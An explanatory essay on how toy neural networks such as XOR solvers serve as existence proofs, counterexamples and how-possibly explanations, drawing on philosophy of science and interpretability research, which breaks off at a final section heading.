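# Toy models as existence proofs, counterexamples and how-possibly explanations in deep learning

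## Neural networks, toy models and existence proofs

In deep learning, a toy model is a network, dataset or training rule simplified so far that a researcher can fully work out or inspect its behaviour. Researchers use it to learn about a target, the real system, which is usually a large trained network in practical use. Many toy models serve as existence proofs, which show that something can happen in a neural network by presenting a network in which it does. How much such an example reveals about the target is a separate and often disputed question, since the toy may have nine adjustable numbers and the target hundreds of billions.

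### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The most common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, show that a stack of linear layers is itself a linear function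 of its input, so without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute.

Training means adjusting the weights (the term usually includes the biases) until the outputs are good enough. The loss measures how bad the outputs are, for example by the average squared difference between the network's answers and the right ones. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. It repeats this step, often millions of times. If θ is the list of all the weights, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

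The loss function defines a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. The lowest point is the global minimum. A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and it is a bad local minimum if some distant setting has lower loss. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so it can stop in a bad local minimum. This cannot happen for a linear model with squared error, because the landscape is a single bowl. Networks with hidden ReLU layers have no such guarantee, and their final weights depend on their initial weights.

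The final aim of training is low error on new examples, not just low loss on the training examples. Training error is the error on the examples used for training, and test error is the error on new examples of the same kind. A network can have zero training error but a large test error, for instance if its weights have in effect stored each training example.

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Its ordinary layers process each position separately, and its attention layers carry information between positions. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by trained weights to produce a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives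 a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. The layer then averages the values in those proportions and adds the result to the vector at the position that supplied the query. Most attention layers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In a model that writes text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

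### Toy models, witnesses and counterexamples

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of a deep learning system (architecture, data, task and learning rule). Researchers can write down all four and record every weight and activation along the way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding these systems to complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that nobody can follow by hand.

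A toy model removes some of that complexity on purpose. Removing every nonlinear function, for example, leaves a deep linear network. It can compute only linear functions, but its training still shows behaviour familiar from ordinary networks, such as learning some parts of a task well before others. Simon and colleagues compare such cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, which are simple enough to solve and give intuition about many other systems. They also acknowledge that another popular simplification, which treats the network as linear in its weights, fails to capture how real networks change their internal representations during training.

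An existence proof shows that something is possible, either by giving an example or by proving that one exists. The witness is the particular network, dataset or set of weights that makes the claim true. A counterexample is a witness against a claim that was supposed to hold in all cases. The same small network can serve both purposes, depending on what people believed beforehand.

### A complete example: XOR

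The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The simplest network to try is a single linear threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Such a unit can compute other logical functions, such as AND (with both weights at 1 and a bias of −1) and OR (with the same weights and a bias of 0).

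For XOR no weights will do. Suppose some did. Each of the four inputs then imposes a condition:

- (0,0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. Geometrically, the unit divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line has (1,0) and (0,1) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other.

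XOR is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a threshold unit can compute every logical function of two inputs. A threshold unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen such functions, all except XOR and its negation, but one exception is enough to refute a claim about every function. The impossibility of computing XOR is a different kind of result. It covers infinitely many settings of the weights, so trying out weights could not have established it.

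Now allow two hidden ReLU units. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give a solution that amounts to the formula

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

There are only four inputs to check.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

One hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The other stays at zero unless both inputs are on, in which case its weight of −2 cancels the count. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the hidden layer sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same pair of activations, so a straight line can separate the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0. The formula is a witness for the claim that some network with two hidden ReLU units computes XOR, and it proves the claim without any training.

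### Representable, learnable, used

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville put this example under the heading "Learning XOR", although, as they acknowledge, they simply specify the weights. The heading conflates learnability with representability. A function is representable if some setting of a network's weights computes it, and learnable if a stated training procedure reaches such a setting from ordinary starting weights. A separate question is whether a given trained network uses the mechanism that a researcher had in mind. The table above shows that XOR is representable, but not that it is learnable or that a trained network would use this mechanism.

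The formula has zero loss, so it is a global minimum, and gradient descent could in principle reach it. It could also get stuck. If the same network has biases of −3 on both hidden units and an output bias of ½, both hidden units output 0 on all four inputs. The network then always outputs ½, with a mean squared error of ¼. Small changes to the hidden weights leave both units at 0, so small changes to the output weights have no effect, and moving the output bias away from ½ increases the loss. The network is therefore at a bad local minimum, even though its nine weights and biases can represent the function perfectly.

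How often training fails depends on the whole procedure, including the size of the network. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, analysed a version of XOR with inputs of +1 and −1. Their network has no biases, k hidden ReLU units that count positively towards the output and k that count negatively. The smallest size that can represent XOR is k = 2. At that size, they proved, gradient descent ends with at least one of the four inputs wrong with probability at least 0.75. This bound comes from the random starting weights. Two of the inputs, (1,1) and (−1,−1), need a positive output, and each needs a positive unit that is active on it. Each positive unit starts active on one or the other with equal chance, so the two units cover both inputs only half the time. The same holds for the two negative units and the remaining inputs, so all four inputs are covered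 with probability one quarter. With k above 16, gradient descent succeeds with probability above 0.997. Only the width differs between the two cases. A claim that a function is learnable therefore needs to specify the network's size, the training rule and the starting weights.

More recent work shows which solutions training finds when it succeeds. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR from independent random starts. Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². A network can miss this strict cut-off and still classify all four inputs correctly, so 296 is a lower bound on the successes. The 296 networks fell into six types. One type matches the hand-picked textbook formula up to scale: after the inputs are recoded from ±1 to 0 and 1, its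 standard form is √2 times the formula, minus a constant. Gradient descent found this solution in only 34 of the 1,000 runs.

A larger group, of 83 networks, has the standard form ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with the same rescaling, which is the absolute difference between the inputs. It also gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs, but it compares the inputs, whereas the textbook formula counts them. The two formulas give different outputs at (½, ½), which was not in the training data: the counting formula gives 1 and the comparing formula gives 0. Someone who knew only the textbook witness and that a trained network computes XOR would have no good reason to think that the network works in the textbook way. Theiss and colleagues add that other optimizers or starting distributions might produce further types.

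One can read the mechanism of a network with two hidden units off its weights, but this soon becomes harder as networks grow. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. The usual criteria for a good explanation did not determine which interpretation was the mechanism in use. Méloux and colleagues grant that their networks are toys and that large language models may be different, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

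Learning theorists still use XOR as an example. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026), for instance, concerns training a two-layer ReLU network on XOR with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from samples of the data.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

XOR became famous through *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book. The perceptron was a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about a decade earlier. In the form Minsky and Papert studied, it has a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to a limited part of the input, and a single threshold unit with adjustable weights that combines their outputs. They proved that such a machine cannot compute parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd or even) unless at least one detector connects to every input. XOR is parity for two inputs.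 They also proved that deciding whether a figure is connected requires detectors that take in more of the image as the image grows.

These theorems concern what a network can represent. For the perceptron, they also settled what it can learn, because Rosenblatt and colleagues had shown that its training rule finds suitable weights in finitely many steps whenever such weights exist. They did not settle this for networks with trainable hidden layers. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, as the book itself mentions. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course text, recounts that in 1969 one could design an XOR network by hand, but no broadly effective method existed for training networks with several layers.

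Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. People have often blamed it for the field's decline in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much it contributed. Minsky and Papert encouraged the broader reading of the book. They judged that the extension to several layers would prove "sterile", and in 1971 they wrote that they believed networks with hidden layers could do little more than simple perceptrons. Their theorems did not support this conjecture. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, who were by then training such networks, called the pessimism misplaced.

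The following sections discuss the parts of an argument from a toy model, roughly in the order a researcher meets them. They start with the wording of the claim, which may be no more than a how-possibly explanation, meaning an account of how a phenomenon could come about that doesn't claim it does come about this way. They then describe ways to build and check a case, from loss landscapes that can be solved exactly to transformers with hand-written weights. The later sections discuss what a counterexample refutes when the original claim was only about what usually happens, and then what kind of test in a trained model would show that a possible mechanism is the actual one.

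## Deciding which kind of claim a toy model supports

The sentence "neural networks can learn XOR" may mean that some setting of the weights computes XOR, that some training run reaches such a setting, or that most runs do. Each reading needs different evidence, so a researcher with a toy model has to start by writing out the claim with its quantifiers, which are words such as "some", "every" and "most" that fix how many cases the claim covers.

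### Five forms of claim

In the table, C is a class of networks, X is something a network does, and M is a mechanism that might produce X.

| Form of the claim | Deep-learning example | What one toy model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some network in C does X. | Some network with two hidden ReLU units computes XOR. | Prove it, if the toy belongs to C |
| Every network in C does X. | In every ReLU network, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. | Refute it, but not prove it |
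| Networks in C typically do X. | Gradient descent usually brings wide ReLU networks to zero training error. | Neither, unless the claim is about the toy set-up itself |
| M could produce X. | A language model could repeat a name from earlier in the text by means of an attention head that copies it. | Support it, and in one sense of "could" prove it |
| M produces X in this trained network. | This language model repeats names by means of an attention head that copies them. | Suggest it as a hypothesis |

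A counterexample to "every network does X" proves that some network fails to do X. For example, the XOR network that gives ½ on every input is at a bad local minimum, which refutes the table's claim about local minima. "No network does X" is also a claim about every network, so one example can refute it but not prove it.

The condition that the toy belongs to C is easy to overlook. A network with hand-picked weights belongs to the class of networks with two hidden ReLU units, but not to the class of networks that gradient descent produces, so it cannot prove that some trained network computes XOR by counting its inputs. Proving that requires training a network, as Theiss and colleagues did.

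The order of the quantifiers matters too. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute each of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs with some setting of its weights, but no single setting computes all sixteen. The sentence "some network fits every dataset" can mean either that each dataset has a network that fits it or that one network fits them all.

A claim about what networks typically do needs a range of cases (architectures, data and starting weights) and the proportion of them in which the claim holds. If the range is unstated, it is hard to tell what would count against the claim, including whether a proposed counterexample does. A single network is at most one case in that range, but a toy set-up can cover many, because a researcher can vary its starting weights or analyse them all at once. Brutzkus and Globerson's proof that gradient descent nearly always succeeds on XOR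 in wide enough networks is a typical-case result. It covers random starting weights on one small task, and extending it to other tasks would take a further argument.

The last two forms involve explanation, since they concern why a network does X as well as whether it does. Only one of them includes the word "could", and philosophers have debated that difference since the 1950s.

### How-possibly explanation

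In an example that the philosopher of history William Dray took from a magazine, a radio announcer at a baseball game said that a long fly ball was going to hit high on the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how. The spectators saw the fielder run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field. Dray held that this explains how the catch could have happened. It removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, but it does not show that the catch had to happen, since the fielder might still have dropped the ball.

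*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray's work, recounts that Dray was arguing against the covering-law model of explanation. On that model, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel, the model's best-known defender, distinguishes such deductive explanations from inductive ones, in which statistical laws make the event probable. The ladder story is neither, since nobody could infer from the ladder that the fielder would make the catch. Hempel therefore considered a how-possibly explanation incomplete, not a separate kind of explanation.

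The literature is still divided on this. Verreault-Julien's doctoral thesis, *Understanding With Models*, sorts accounts of how-possibly explanation into a Dray type, which treats it as a distinct kind of explanation, and a Hempel type, which treats it as a how-actually explanation that lacks confirmation. But an explanation can be incomplete in more than one way. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes potential explanations from partial ones. Potential explanations usually come as a range of rivals whose truth the author leaves open, while partial ones establish that some mechanism produced the phenomenon but leave out the details. Dray's baseball story is closer to a partial explanation, because the fielder did climb the ladder. A toy model usually has the opposite shortcoming, since its mechanism may be specified down to the last weight without any evidence that it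 operates anywhere else.

A more recent account makes the possibility itself the thing a how-possibly explanation asserts. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q", where p is the phenomenon and q is whatever explains it. It is true only if p is the case, q is the case, and p holds because of q. A how-possibly explanation has the form

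◊(p because q),

where the diamond means "it is possible that". Such a claim can be true or false like any other. Competition with modern humans and changes in the environment are both possible explanations of the disappearance of the Neanderthals, for example, although there is only one actual explanation, which may combine several factors.

"Possible" has two common readings. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is objectively possible if the things involved are capable of it, whatever anyone knows. A toy model proves objective possibilities. If a researcher builds a small transformer with an attention head that copies names, this shows that attention heads can copy names. It does not show that a particular language model might, for all we know, work this way, because someone may already have looked inside that model and found no such head. Objective possibilities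 can also be closer to or further from the actual world. Verreault-Julien notes that scientists usually care about the close ones. For neural networks, a mechanism that gradient descent never reaches would be a distant possibility.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

The usual example in this literature is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to an empty square if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if at least three match it. From a random start, the coins soon separate into blocks of the same kind, even though the rule would let each coin stay in a mixed neighbourhood.

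Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask what kind of understanding a toy model can give. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it is not. Their example of an embedded model contains only the Sun and one planet. Newton's laws yield an elliptical orbit in this model, although the real solar system contains other planets and moons.

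An embedded model, they argue, gives how-actually understanding under two conditions. The theory must provide a way to interpret and justify the model's false assumptions, and the explanation must come out at least approximately true under that interpretation. The planet model meets both. Newtonian mechanics tells an astronomer how to put the missing planets back and calculate a better orbit, and the simple ellipse is already close to the real one. (Understanding also requires that the scientist grasp the model, which is where simplicity helps.)

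Schelling's model has no such theory behind it. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways to defend its assumptions. The first is to put the missing factors back, as the astronomer does, but here no theory shows how to do so. The second is to argue that the missing factors do not affect the result, but income and education may well affect where people live. The third is to argue that the model correctly describes how people would tend to behave if nothing interfered. In real cities many things interfere, and no known law gives the combined effect of mild preferences, incomes and everything else. They conclude that the model explains only how segregation could arise. They make this claim about some autonomous models, including Schelling's, and leave open that others explain more.

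A how-possibly explanation is still useful on this view. Schelling's explanation corrected the belief that segregation must result from racist attitudes. A toy model can also be the first step towards a more accurate one. In one model of incomes, randomly chosen pairs of people pool all their money and divide it at random. A successor in which people save part of their money fits the income data better. But added realism can make a model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues mention a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated individuals, which they think is too complex for anyone to grasp.

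The deep linear network, which has no nonlinear activation functions, is hard to classify as an embedded toy model because it is difficult to justify leaving out the nonlinearity. The gradient descent rule governs its training exactly as it governs that of its target, a ReLU network. However, the rule doesn't show how much the omission matters. An astronomer who leaves Jupiter out of a model can calculate from Newton's laws how far Jupiter shifts the Earth's orbit. The gradient descent rule gives no comparable estimate of how ReLU units change the order in which a network learns the parts of a task. To find out, the researcher has to put the ReLU units back and train the network, and then has a second network to explain.

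Physics has a similar case in the MIT bag model, which treats a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere with quarks moving freely inside. Physicists have the underlying theory, quantum chromodynamics, but at low energies they can solve it only with large computer simulations. The bag model keeps one central feature of the theory, the confinement of quarks, but is connected to it by a plausible story instead of a derivation. Reutlinger and colleagues count the model as autonomous and leave open what kind of understanding it gives. The deep linear network belongs in the same category when it is used to explain ReLU networks. It gives a how-possibly explanation of why they learn some parts of a task before others, with better theoretical support than Schelling had for cities. If the claim is about deep linear networks themselves, the model omits nothing, so there is no question about what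 kind of understanding it gives.

Deep learning researchers have an advantage over Schelling because they can build the intermediate cases, whereas he could not rerun the history of Chicago with one factor removed. The 2026 blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* recommends constructing a path of networks from the toy to the real model and looking for where the behaviour changes. If it never changes, the how-possibly explanation gains support at every step. If it does, the researcher learns which omitted factor matters.

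### Does a real tendency explain anything?

The philosopher James Nguyen thinks this line of argument underrates toy models. In Nguyen's view, a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it if its users know how to translate facts about the model into claims about the target. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, repeats Nguyen's example of a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. The inverted photograph looks less like Obama than the original does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from either one.

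On the board in Schelling's model, segregation is close to inevitable, but this result translates only into the claim that weak preferences make a city susceptible to segregation. That claim can be true of Chicago even if other forces there are stronger or override the preferences altogether. Nguyen finds it plausible that models read this way explain how things actually happen.

Verreault-Julien accepts the first half of this and rejects the second. Mild preferences do tend to produce segregation, so the model is accurate about them, but a tendency can exist without contributing to the outcome. If someone smashes a well-packed fragile mug with enormous force, it breaks because of the force and not because it was fragile. The test is whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. For segregation the answer seems to be no, because surveys find that many people want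 their own group to be in the majority, which is far from a mild preference, and housing discrimination may be enough to segregate a city on its own. In the notation above, p and q are both true, but the "because" connecting them is only possible.

The test can fail when two causes are both at work and each would have been sufficient alone. Removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, so the test wrongly rules out both. Verreault-Julien acknowledges that segregation may be such a case. The evidence therefore shows that the how-actually explanation is unsupported, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is false.

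Trained XOR networks give a cleaner example. Networks with two hidden ReLU units have a real tendency to learn to count their inputs. Some of Theiss and colleagues' networks did this, but others learned to compare their inputs instead. The comparing networks also compute XOR and belong to a kind that is susceptible to the counting solution, but counting doesn't explain their behaviour. Nguyen's reading is therefore good enough for a claim about what a kind of network is liable to do, but Verreault-Julien is right to ask for more when the claim is about how a particular trained network works.

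Some philosophers doubt that a toy model needs a target. According to its abstract, *Talk about toy models* argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes a view on which a toy model need only present a possible situation that contradicts an impossibility claim. Whether one can learn about the world from such minimal models is a separate dispute.

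### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. This evidence is what a how-possibly explanation needs to become a how-actually explanation. When Schelling published, nobody had evidence that individual preferences were driving segregation in real cities, so link uncertainty was high. Sullivan judges that surveys in the early 1990s reduced it somewhat.

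Verreault-Julien cites research by the same geographer, William Clark, as evidence on the other side. The two readings are compatible because they concern different mechanisms. Clark's surveys support the claim that preferences contribute to segregation, but they count against the claim that mild preferences do, since the people surveyed had strong ones. Schelling's model contains only mild preferences. Evidence for a broad version of a mechanism can easily be mistaken for evidence for the narrow version in a toy model, so M should be the narrow version.

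Sullivan argues that opacity does not determine how much understanding a neural network gives as a scientific model, although many people assume such networks give little because nobody can follow their inner workings. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque but differ in how strongly they are linked to what they are used to explain. The first identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Its link is strong because dermatologists already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its link is weaker. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, apparently because it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and tests for diabetes are routine. The third predicted people's self-reported sexual orientation from dating-site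 photographs, with a reported accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women when it had five images of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the link to that theory is very weak because the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that this overstates what such networks explain. A network trained on medical records has an empirical connection to its subject, because it has found real statistical dependencies in patient data, but nobody knows which causal mechanisms lie behind those dependencies. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and proposes treating the networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the data without identifying their causes. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a reason to expect the problem to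 be common. In the high-dimensional settings where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms generate practically the same observations, so a network can predict very well without showing which mechanism is real.

In Sullivan's examples, the network is the model and the target is a disease or a population. When a researcher studies a toy network to learn about a large one, the target is also a network. The definition of link uncertainty allows this, and Sullivan says in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to critics, that the target of understanding can be a machine-learning model. But the model is now transparent and the target is opaque. Jensen's objection is therefore much weaker, and Sullivan's term is the better fit for toy models of networks. A toy network that someone has fully worked out has a known mechanism but may have no connection to its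 target, while a network trained on patient data is connected to its target but has no known mechanism.

One could try to create the connection by fitting a simple model to the large network's outputs. Páez calls the result a toy surrogate model. An example is a short decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as an opaque network. The tree is tied to one specific target, but only through inputs and outputs, and it gives no information about the steps the network takes to reach its answers. In effect, this replaces link uncertainty with Jensen's mechanism uncertainty. To support the last claim in the table, that an attention head copies names in this language model, a researcher has to find the head and show that the repetition of names depends on it.

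## Why showing that something can happen costs less than showing that it does

A researcher can show that an attention head can copy names by building one small transformer, choosing its text and weights, and inspecting every number in it. Showing that a particular language model repeats names this way is harder, because the researcher has to take the model as it is and rule out the other ways it might do so. The table lists what each kind of claim requires, where C is again a class of networks, X a behaviour and M a mechanism.

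| Claim | What its author may choose | What the evidence has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Some setting of the weights does X. | Everything, including the weights | One witness, and a check that it does X |
| Training can produce X. | Everything except the final weights | One training run from ordinary starting weights that ends in X |
| Networks in C usually do X. | The range of cases the claim covers | A representative sample from that range, or a proof about all of it |
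| M produces X in this trained network. | Nothing about the network | Measurements of the network, and grounds for rejecting other mechanisms that fit them |
| M produces X in trained networks generally. | The range of cases the claim covers | The same work on every network in a representative sample |

Because an existence claim is about "some" network, a researcher who finds one network too complicated to analyse can pick a simpler one. Nobody can object that the simpler network is unusual, although that would be a fair objection to any of the last three claims.

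Measuring the target would be a large part of the work in most sciences, but it is a small part in deep learning. Simon and colleagues note that few fast-moving sciences give researchers as much freedom in what they can measure. Sampling and ruling out rival explanations take more work.

### The cost of a sample

If a proportion p of the networks trained in a certain way show some effect, the chance that n independently trained networks all show it is pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 29, this is about 0.047. So if 90% or fewer of the networks showed the effect, 29 out of 29 would show it less than 5% of the time. A researcher who sees the effect in all 29 can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of networks trained this way show it. Testing 28 networks would not quite be enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

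Stronger claims require many more networks. To claim with 95% confidence that an effect occurs in at least 99% of networks, rather than at least 90%, a researcher must test 299 networks and find the effect in all of them. If one network doesn't show the effect, even the 90% claim requires 46 networks, with the effect in the other 45.

One network that shows an effect is enough to prove that the effect can occur, however the researcher found that network. Someone who trains 200 networks and publishes the only one that shows the effect has still proved this, but the same selection would invalidate an estimate of how often the effect occurs. Even if the one network were drawn at random, it would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 5% of networks show the effect.

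The 29 networks also have to come from the range the claim covers. If they share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in their starting weights, the result supports a claim only about that architecture and dataset. Training a second copy of one of the largest language models just to see whether an effect recurs is rarely affordable, so general claims about these models tend to rest on a few that differ in many ways at once.

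Sampling is also a poor way to show that something cannot happen. In the XOR experiment by Theiss and colleagues, 34 of 1,000 training runs ended in the textbook solution, which counts the inputs and can be written down by hand without any training. At that rate, someone who trained only 29 such networks would have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. They could then conclude, at 95% confidence, only that no more than about 10% of runs end that way.

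### Rival explanations of a fully visible network

A single network can take a lot of work to explain even when it is tiny and every number in it is known. Méloux and colleagues, whose XOR network with two hidden layers of three units was described earlier, wanted to know whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation. They chose networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

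One strategy is to look for a circuit in the network that gives the right answers by itself, then interpret its units as logic gates. The other is to start with an algorithm, such as the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), and look for units whose activations correspond to its intermediate steps.

The test for the algorithm-first strategy is an intervention. On the input (1,0), the OR step of the formula has the value 1. Using this 1 for the OR step when evaluating the formula on (0,0) changes the answer from 0 to 1. The researcher then runs the network on (1,0), records the activation of the unit that supposedly computes OR, and runs the network on (0,0) with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. If the network's answer also changes to 1, the unit passes for this pair of inputs. A perfect score requires the formula and the network to agree on all sixteen pairs.

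Both strategies found far too many perfect candidates. The circuit-first search found the 85 perfect circuits already mentioned, which together have 45,543 interpretations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to place their steps in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each formula. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they meet the same standards for the same behaviour but differ in the algorithm or its location, and they count most of these explanations as incompatible.

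Their listing for another XOR network shows how one unit can have two readings. A unit in its second hidden layer is most active on (1,1), less active on (0,0) and least active when the inputs differ. The unit computes AND if we treat activations above 0.397 as 1, but it tests whether the inputs are equal if we lower the threshold to 0.151. Each reading fits into a complete account of the network. On the AND reading, the neighbouring unit computes XOR and the output unit passes it on. On the equality reading, the output unit computes XOR by negating the equality test.

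Two of the 24 interpretations of this circuit differ only in the output gate, and only for a combination of values that no input produces. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms. But the search also missed candidates, because it excluded every interpretation that spreads a gate over several units.

The number of explanations grew with network size when Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment using two hidden layers of k units each. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid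 circuits in its last few layers alone.

However, the number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. Having to use its units efficiently seems to reduce the number of competing explanations for what a network does. The same might be true of large models trained on many tasks, but we can't infer that from networks with three units per layer.

Finding one of the 85 circuits was enough to prove that some part of the XOR network computes XOR by itself. To call that circuit the mechanism, a researcher needs a reason to reject the other 84, and preferring the smallest circuit is a weak reason. Méloux and colleagues question why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also describe a pragmatic alternative,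 in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Several incompatible explanations can then be acceptable, but this standard takes less work to meet because it gives up the how-actually claim.

### Finding a witness and checking it

An existence claim can need little evidence and still take years of work, because finding an example may be much harder than checking one. A recent case from pure mathematics is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge announced on July 20, 2026. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew for raising the question and acknowledged that work by an AI system, Claude Fable, had led to the counterexample.

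The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. If such a map has an inverse near every point, then according to the conjecture it has an inverse overall, so no two points can end up in the same place. To test the first condition, one computes the Jacobian determinant, a polynomial built from the map's derivatives, and sees whether it is a constant other than zero. The counterexample has n = 3 and sends (x, y, z) to the point with the coordinates

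- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with school algebra. For instance, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Ramos and colleagues also checked the example with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

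Finding the map was harder. Its three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must be zero, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

A witness also settles the question before anyone understands why it works. Tao's post, written a day after the announcement, rebuilds the example from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three points share an image. Tao still lacks a fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step, but the example disproves the conjecture in three dimensions anyway. The two-dimensional case remains open, since a witness with three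 variables has no bearing on it.

With neural networks, too, an example is enough to show that a property is possible if a finite calculation can confirm that the example has it, as with checking the four rows of the XOR table. Other properties require a proof as well as an example. Confirming that a setting of the weights is a local minimum involves comparing it with infinitely many nearby settings, and confirming that a network does well on new data involves inputs that nobody has listed.

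### Are cheap results empty?

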